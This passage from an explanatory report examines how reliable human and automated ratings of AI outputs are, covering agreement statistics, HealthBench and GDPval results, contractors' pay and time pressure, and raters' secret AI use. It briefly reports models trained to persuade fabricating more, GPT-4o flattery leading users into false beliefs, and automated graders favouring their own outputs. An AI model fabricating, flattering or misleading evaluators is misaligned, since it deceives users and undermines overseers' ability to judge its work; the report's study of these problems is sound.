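Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill, so the effect could be weaker for experts or for people with more time. They warn that developers who check a few outputs themselves can also be misled.

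Singh and colleagues later trained copies of a small model on data in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Chatbot Arena. On difficult prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with another model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The win rate more than doubled while accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. However, an automated judge stood in for the voters, and there is little reason to expect practice with chat prompts to improve a model's knowledge. The experiment shows that a gain in preference may not extend to other abilities, but it doesn't show that the gain misleads anyone. The 2026 study of persuasion gives more direct evidence of misleading, because rewarding models for changing readers' beliefs led them to fabricate more.

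### Disagreement about values

Two groups can disagree without either being wrong. If contractors prefer short answers and users prefer long ones, they differ in taste, and neither group's ratings can be used to correct the other's. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) makes this point about experts as well as ordinary annotators. It argues that their disagreement is part of what researchers should study, and cites work by Davani and colleagues in which majority voting erased important differences between annotators.

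Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with ignoring such differences. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a model that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49% of people every time. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints everyone about half the time. A model with information about each person's preference could satisfy everyone. The researchers therefore propose reward models that adapt to a new user from a few examples. Where people already agree, these models have no advantage and may need more training data.

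Existing reward models adapt poorly to varied tastes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on prompts with four answers in different linguistic styles, where the best answer depended on the user's preference. The most accurate model chose correctly 49.27% of the time. OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default personality can suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

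Raters can still be wrong about questions that have a right answer, such as whether a program works. If contractors accept a faulty program and engineers reject it, the contractors have made a mistake, and a developer who averages the two groups' verdicts keeps half of it. Differences in taste can persist however much time and evidence raters have, but more of either should reduce disagreements about questions with a right answer. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' questions came from people who had no time limit.

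Many ratings mix the two kinds of question. Someone who rates medical advice may be judging both whether the dose is correct and whether the tone is too blunt. If the developer asks about these separately, pharmacists can check the dose and patients can say which tone they prefer. If the developer asks only for an overall rating, advice with a dangerous dose can still score well because its tone is pleasant.

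The same distinction between preference and error limits what the comparisons with experts can prove. How much an assistant should leave to the user's judgement is partly a question of values, so the crowd workers who disagreed with *HumanAgencyBench*'s researchers were not necessarily wrong. Trained experts may apply a theory of empathy more accurately, but the person who needs comfort may care most about being treated kindly. GPT-4o users who liked its compliments were expressing a preference, but any it persuaded of a false belief were mistaken.

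Legibility can usually be tested even where preferences differ. A developer could write one explanation of a diagnosis for patients and another for physicians, then check whether each group can tell a correct diagnosis from a mistaken one.

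## How reliable contractor ratings are

If ten contractors find a model's explanation clear, another ten might not. Ratings are reliable if other raters, or the same raters on another occasion, would give the same ones, and valid if they measure what the developer wants to know. Ratings can be reliable without being valid. For example, two contractors who both pick the longer answer without reading either will agree every time, but the developer can't tell from their agreement which answer is right.

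### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two contractors judge the same 100 answers and each calls 70 of them good.

| | B says good | B says bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says good | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A says bad | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers. But if each had picked 70 answers at random, both would have said "good" 49% of the time and "bad" 9% of the time, for a chance agreement of 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the pair filled. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for chance agreement:

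$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

The same raw agreement can correspond to very different kappas, depending on how often the raters say "good".

| Answers each rater calls good | Chance agreement | Kappa if they agree on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the last row, each contractor rejects ten answers, but they never reject the same one. Their 80% agreement would look respectable in a report, even though the ratings are useless for finding bad answers.

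Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, for example by squaring the difference between two ratings, so that 4 and 5 count as a disagreement of 1, while 1 and 5 count as a disagreement of 16.

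For the two contractors above, alpha is also about 0.52. The two measures differ when one rater is stricter. If A calls 90 answers good and B calls only 50 of those good, kappa is 0.20 but alpha is 0.05. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's ratings separately, while alpha pools them, so a difference in strictness lowers alpha more.

### Separating items, severity and disagreement

A rating can be high because the item is good, because the rater is generous, or because this rater happened to like this item:

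$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s score for item $i$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $a_i$ is how far above or below that average the pool as a whole places the item, $b_j$ is the rater's severity, and $e_{ij}$ is everything left over, including momentary lapses.

Suppose that these three terms have variances of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. If the same raters judge every item, a strict rater lowers all the scores equally and the ranking of the items stays the same. The reliability of a ranking based on the average of $k$ raters is then

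$$\frac{0.50}{0.50 + 0.40/k}$$

If each item gets different raters, severity adds to the noise, and 0.50 replaces 0.40 in the formula.

| Raters per item | Same raters for every item | Different raters for each item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Ratings can't correlate with true quality more strongly than the square root of their reliability. With the same raters throughout, this limit is 0.75 for one rater and 0.93 for five.

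The ratings may fall well short of that limit. Suppose that only 0.30 of the 0.50 reflects quality and the other 0.20 reflects the whole pool's preference for long answers. Quality then accounts for 33% of the variation in one rater's scores, 52% of the variation in the average of five raters' scores, and never more than 60%, however many raters are averaged. Adding raters from this pool pushes reliability towards 1 but, as with a panel of automated judges, leaves the shared bias in place. If every contractor also scores every answer one point too high, the extra point is absorbed into $\mu$ and changes none of these figures. Detecting either bias requires a standard from outside the pool, such as an answer key or the professional translators whose rankings differed from those of crowd workers.

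*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response from OpenAI's medical benchmark met a particular criterion. Differences in how strictly physicians judged explained 2.4% of the variation, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% as noise, but their model had no separate term for the individual case, so that figure also includes real differences between responses. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that more than one of them judged. A rough calculation from that rate puts disagreement at about 60% of all the variation. One physician's verdict would then have a reliability of about 0.4, and the average of three about 0.67.

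No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences of opinion and how much from inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 53% of the time.

### Paid experts and automated graders

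*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compared unlabelled work from a model and a human expert. A professional's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average. Pairs of professionals agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time.

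These figures count a win against a tie as half an agreement and don't correct for chance. Two graders choosing winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, and chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o's work beat the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons. Two graders who picked it at random at that rate, with no ties, would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for weaker models and suggest that these models' work is easier to tell apart from a human's, but chance may explain part of this. They consider kappa and alpha, which correct for chance, less suitable for scores with three ordered values, although alpha can handle ordered scores.

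Other professionals also reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the new reviewer thought GPT-5's work was better.

The automated grader agreed less with professionals when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own outputs. An average over all models would hide this difference.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical benchmark HealthBench, also checked automated graders on 52 cases that overlap with the English original. It reports balanced F1, which is high only if a grader correctly identifies most of the criteria a response meets and most of those it doesn't. MedHELM, a set of medical tests that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, uses the intraclass correlation, which resembles the reliability of a single rater.

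| Evaluation | Measure | Experts with each other | Automated grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Agreement, ties count half | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| HealthBench | Agreement | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| HealthBench, 52 cases | Balanced F1 | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |
| MedHELM | Intraclass correlation | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The automated graders come close to the experts in each row, but matching noisy experts is a modest standard. In the invented example, two raters' scores correlate at 0.50. A perfect measure of the pool's shared opinion would correlate with each of them at 0.71, so a grader that reaches only 0.50 has plenty of room to improve. Borgohain and Mariathas think the panel of models in MedHELM did slightly better than clinicians because it was more consistent, not because it had better judgement.

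A rater's score also depends on the reference it is compared with. The two physicians who graded answers for *JHealthBench-L* had a balanced F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.512 with each other, much like the two invented contractors. Against the final labels, made after their disagreements were settled, one scored 0.858 and the other 0.898. Those labels include each physician's own verdicts wherever the two agreed, so the project used 0.756 as its reference line for automated graders.

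Automated graders also disagree with each other. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had three strong models from different families grade pairs of HealthBench answers as a win, tie or loss. All three agreed on about 38% of the pairs, only two agreed on 53.6%, and all three differed on 8.8%.

### The conditions contractors work under

GDPval's graders had far more time than most contractors get. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, more than half of those with a set time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. AWU-CWA is a trade union, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to respond. One freelancer who rated for a leading AI lab told bianet, in *Humans in the machine*, that the client had sharply cut the time for each task. Workers lost their pay for tasks that ran over.

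Google's raters have described similar pressure. OSnews quotes a Bloomberg report that some deadlines for checking an answer were as short as three minutes during early work for Google's chatbot. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that a rater told the Guardian she had to rush her work on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does not directly affect its models. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* reports that when the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 raters in 2025, Google said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions.

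These accounts describe working conditions and do not measure errors. Still, someone with three minutes can check an answer's tone, length and layout but probably not a dosage. Hurried contractors may agree well because they all check the same easy things, so a time limit can make ratings less valid even when their reliability looks good.

Fatigue and practice can also distort ratings, as they may have in the flawed pilot in which ten contractors judged maths solutions. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a Kenyan data worker whose shift at Sama, which supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems, ran from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. A developer can measure fatigue by giving raters the same few items at the start and end of a shift.

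#### Payment for finished tasks

Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, hires raters as independent contractors and pays them per task, according to Arends. Raters who take longer to be careful therefore earn less per hour. At a hypothetical rate of $1.50 per comparison, a rater who takes three minutes earns $30 an hour, and one who takes six minutes earns $15.

Pay rules can also affect which outputs enter the data. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, published in circe, describes a friend of the writer who set maths questions for Outlier and was paid nothing for a question if the model solved it quickly. Reviewing other people's questions paid $25 an hour, half the advertised rate. In La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, a Spanish mathematician says he often has to write a prompt that leads the model to make an error in at least one of its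 two answers. Questions that a model fails are useful for training, but a contributor who needs an error has a reason to count a doubtful step as one. The error rate in such data is also a poor guide to how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.

La Nación describes a study of 35 European contributors to Outlier, many of whom got between 70% and 100% of their income from the platform. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Outlier's terms let it suspend payment during an investigation and close an account without notice for any reason. A rater who depends on Outlier for income and could lose the account without notice may hesitate to defend an unusual verdict.

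Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. As of 17 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval. The claims do not concern the accuracy of anyone's ratings.

#### Unclear tasks and unfamiliar subjects

HealthBench offers the best evidence that missing information leads to disagreement. Physicians had separately labelled some prompts by the kind of uncertainty in them.

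| Kind of prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Unclear prompts more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Raters also disagreed slightly more on criteria that required a value judgement. But the labels in the table explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would probably remain even if the prompts were clearer.

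Contractors also get tasks on subjects they don't know. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. Until December 2024, the guidelines for GlobalLogic's raters told them to skip prompts that required specialist knowledge, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. New instructions that month told them not to skip these prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their field.

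Google answered that raters also judge style and format, which requires no special expertise. That answer is reasonable if the developer keeps those ratings separate from accuracy ratings.

#### Raters who use AI tools

More than ten thousand contractors work on some OpenAI projects, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). The rules forbid them to use AI for the work, and two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for it. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

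It is hard to say how often contractors use language models to produce their ratings. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. The figure may be lower for ratings, because they require less writing. Blocking copy and paste or showing prompts as images reduces the use of language models but does not end it.

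Secret AI use can make ratings look more reliable. Suppose the two contractors in the first example disagree on 20 answers, ten of which are among the 20 hardest. If both paste the 20 hardest answers into the same chatbot and copy its verdicts, their agreement rises from 80% to 90%. Kappa rises from 0.52 to 0.76, provided each still calls 70% of the answers good. The developer might conclude that the raters had improved, when in fact both had copied the same chatbot. Comparing an automated judge with these contractors would then partly mean comparing one model with another.

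Another contractor told Cox that they choose at random or deliberately pick the worst output, though they doubted this made much difference among hundreds of raters. Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer output A to output B. If a tenth of all raters choose at random, A gets 77% of the votes, and if that tenth vote against their own preferences, A gets 74%. A still wins easily in both cases, but if a tenth of raters coordinated to vote for B, they could reverse a 52% preference for A.

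### Repeating published evaluations

Repeating an evaluation with new people can show whether its ratings are repeatable. Loakman and Lin (2024) did this in *ReproHum #0087-01* for a 2020 study of computer-generated explanations in fact-checking. The new raters ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims by how well they covered the important points. The results differed slightly from those of the original study but supported its main conclusions.

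That reproduction covered one criterion from one study, and its organisers and the original researchers supplied instructions. This much help often isn't available. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites two 2023 papers on the problem in language research. One title refers to a "reproducibility crisis in human evaluation", and the other mentions unresponsive authors and experimental flaws. A developer who wants others to repeat a rating study can avoid some of these obstacles by publishing the instructions, time limits, recruitment rules and each rater's verdicts.

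A successful repeat is evidence of reliability, not validity, because new raters from the same pool may share the original raters' bias.

### More items or more raters

A developer who can afford 600 ratings could collect one for each of 600 outputs or six for each of 100. With the invented variances from before, and leaving rater severity aside, the standard error of the system's average score over $N$ items with $k$ ratings each is

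$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50}{N} + \frac{0.40}{Nk}}$$

| Use of 600 ratings | Standard error of the system's average | Reliability of item rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 600 items, 1 rating each | 0.039 | 0.56 |
| 200 items, 3 ratings each | 0.056 | 0.79 |
| 100 items, 6 ratings each | 0.075 | 0.88 |

Rating more items gives a better estimate of how the system does overall, while having more raters per item is better for deciding which particular outputs are clear, or how widely people differ about them.

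Published advice on how many ratings to collect per item seems contradictory partly because studies have different aims. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how often a repeated study would rank systems in the same order. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating for each document than with two ratings for each of half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that for detecting a difference between two models, up to 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings per item across more items.

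In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, the best way to divide a budget between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item depended heavily on the measure. For safety ratings of conversations, comparing majority verdicts took at least 5,000 ratings, at 40 per conversation, to reliably identify the worse model. Comparing the whole spread of opinion needed only 1,000 ratings, at 100 per conversation. For majority verdicts on social media comments, one rating per comment worked best.

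If each conversation gets 100 ratings, a thousand ratings cover only ten conversations. That may be enough to distinguish two models statistically, but ten conversations can't represent everything an overseer will see.

### What quality controls improve and distort

Qualification tests can keep out people who lack the knowledge a task requires. OpenAI required GDPval's experts to have at least four years' experience and to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. But a test also selects people who share the views of whoever wrote the answer key. Suppose that 60% of applicants prefer brief explanations and 40% prefer detailed ones, and that the developer's answer key favours detail. If 10% of the first group and 90% of the second pass, 86% of the qualified raters will prefer detail. Two qualified raters would then agree on such a choice 76% of the time, compared with 52%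 for two randomly chosen applicants, even though most applicants prefer brief explanations.

The same can happen when a developer promotes people whose work it likes. To check GDPval's tasks before any model attempted them, OpenAI's researchers picked experts who had written consistently good tasks and trained them as reviewers. The best reviewers then helped choose more reviewers. This efficiently spreads the researchers' standards, including any that other professionals would not share.

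Removing unusual raters may also achieve little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the overall disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Most of the disagreement was about particular cases, so there were few bad raters to remove.

Test items with known answers, hidden among the ordinary ones, catch guessers well. If a rater has to get 16 of 20 yes-or-no items right, a guesser passes 0.6% of the time. But a careful rater who is right 85% of the time still fails about one time in six, and one who is right 75% of the time fails more than half the time. The test items also need indisputable answers, which makes them easier than much of the real work, and contractors may learn to recognise them.

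Analysts can calculate agreement only if several raters score the same items, and this overlap also lets them correct for some raters being harsher than others. Two raters are often too few. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, so nearly every disagreement was a tie that didn't show which view most physicians would hold. Overlap is also useful only if the raters judge independently. A reviewer who sees the earlier verdict may accept it, and contractors whose pay depends on agreeing with others have a reason to guess the majority view instead of giving their own.

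More time lets raters check substance as well as appearance, but it is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues found that reviewing a model's work on one GDPval task takes, on average, $86 of a professional's time. Even with more time, raters won't have facts that the prompt leaves out. The extra time also changes what the ratings represent, because a nurse with two minutes may be unable to follow an explanation that contractors could follow after an hour's study.

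AI-assisted critique, in which a model points out possible faults for the rater to check, could help contractors find errors they would otherwise miss. In the debate experiments, people judged more accurately after hearing two opposing models, but one-sided advice seemed less useful. For GDPval's tasks, OpenAI had models flag possible problems and told the experts to treat the flags as suggestions. A rater who accepted every criticism would reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

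Raters who all read the same critique will tend to agree because they share an influence, as will contractors who secretly consult the same chatbot. Recording each rater's verdict before and after they read the critique shows how much it changed the verdict. The first verdict is the better guide to whether an overseer without a critique could read the output.
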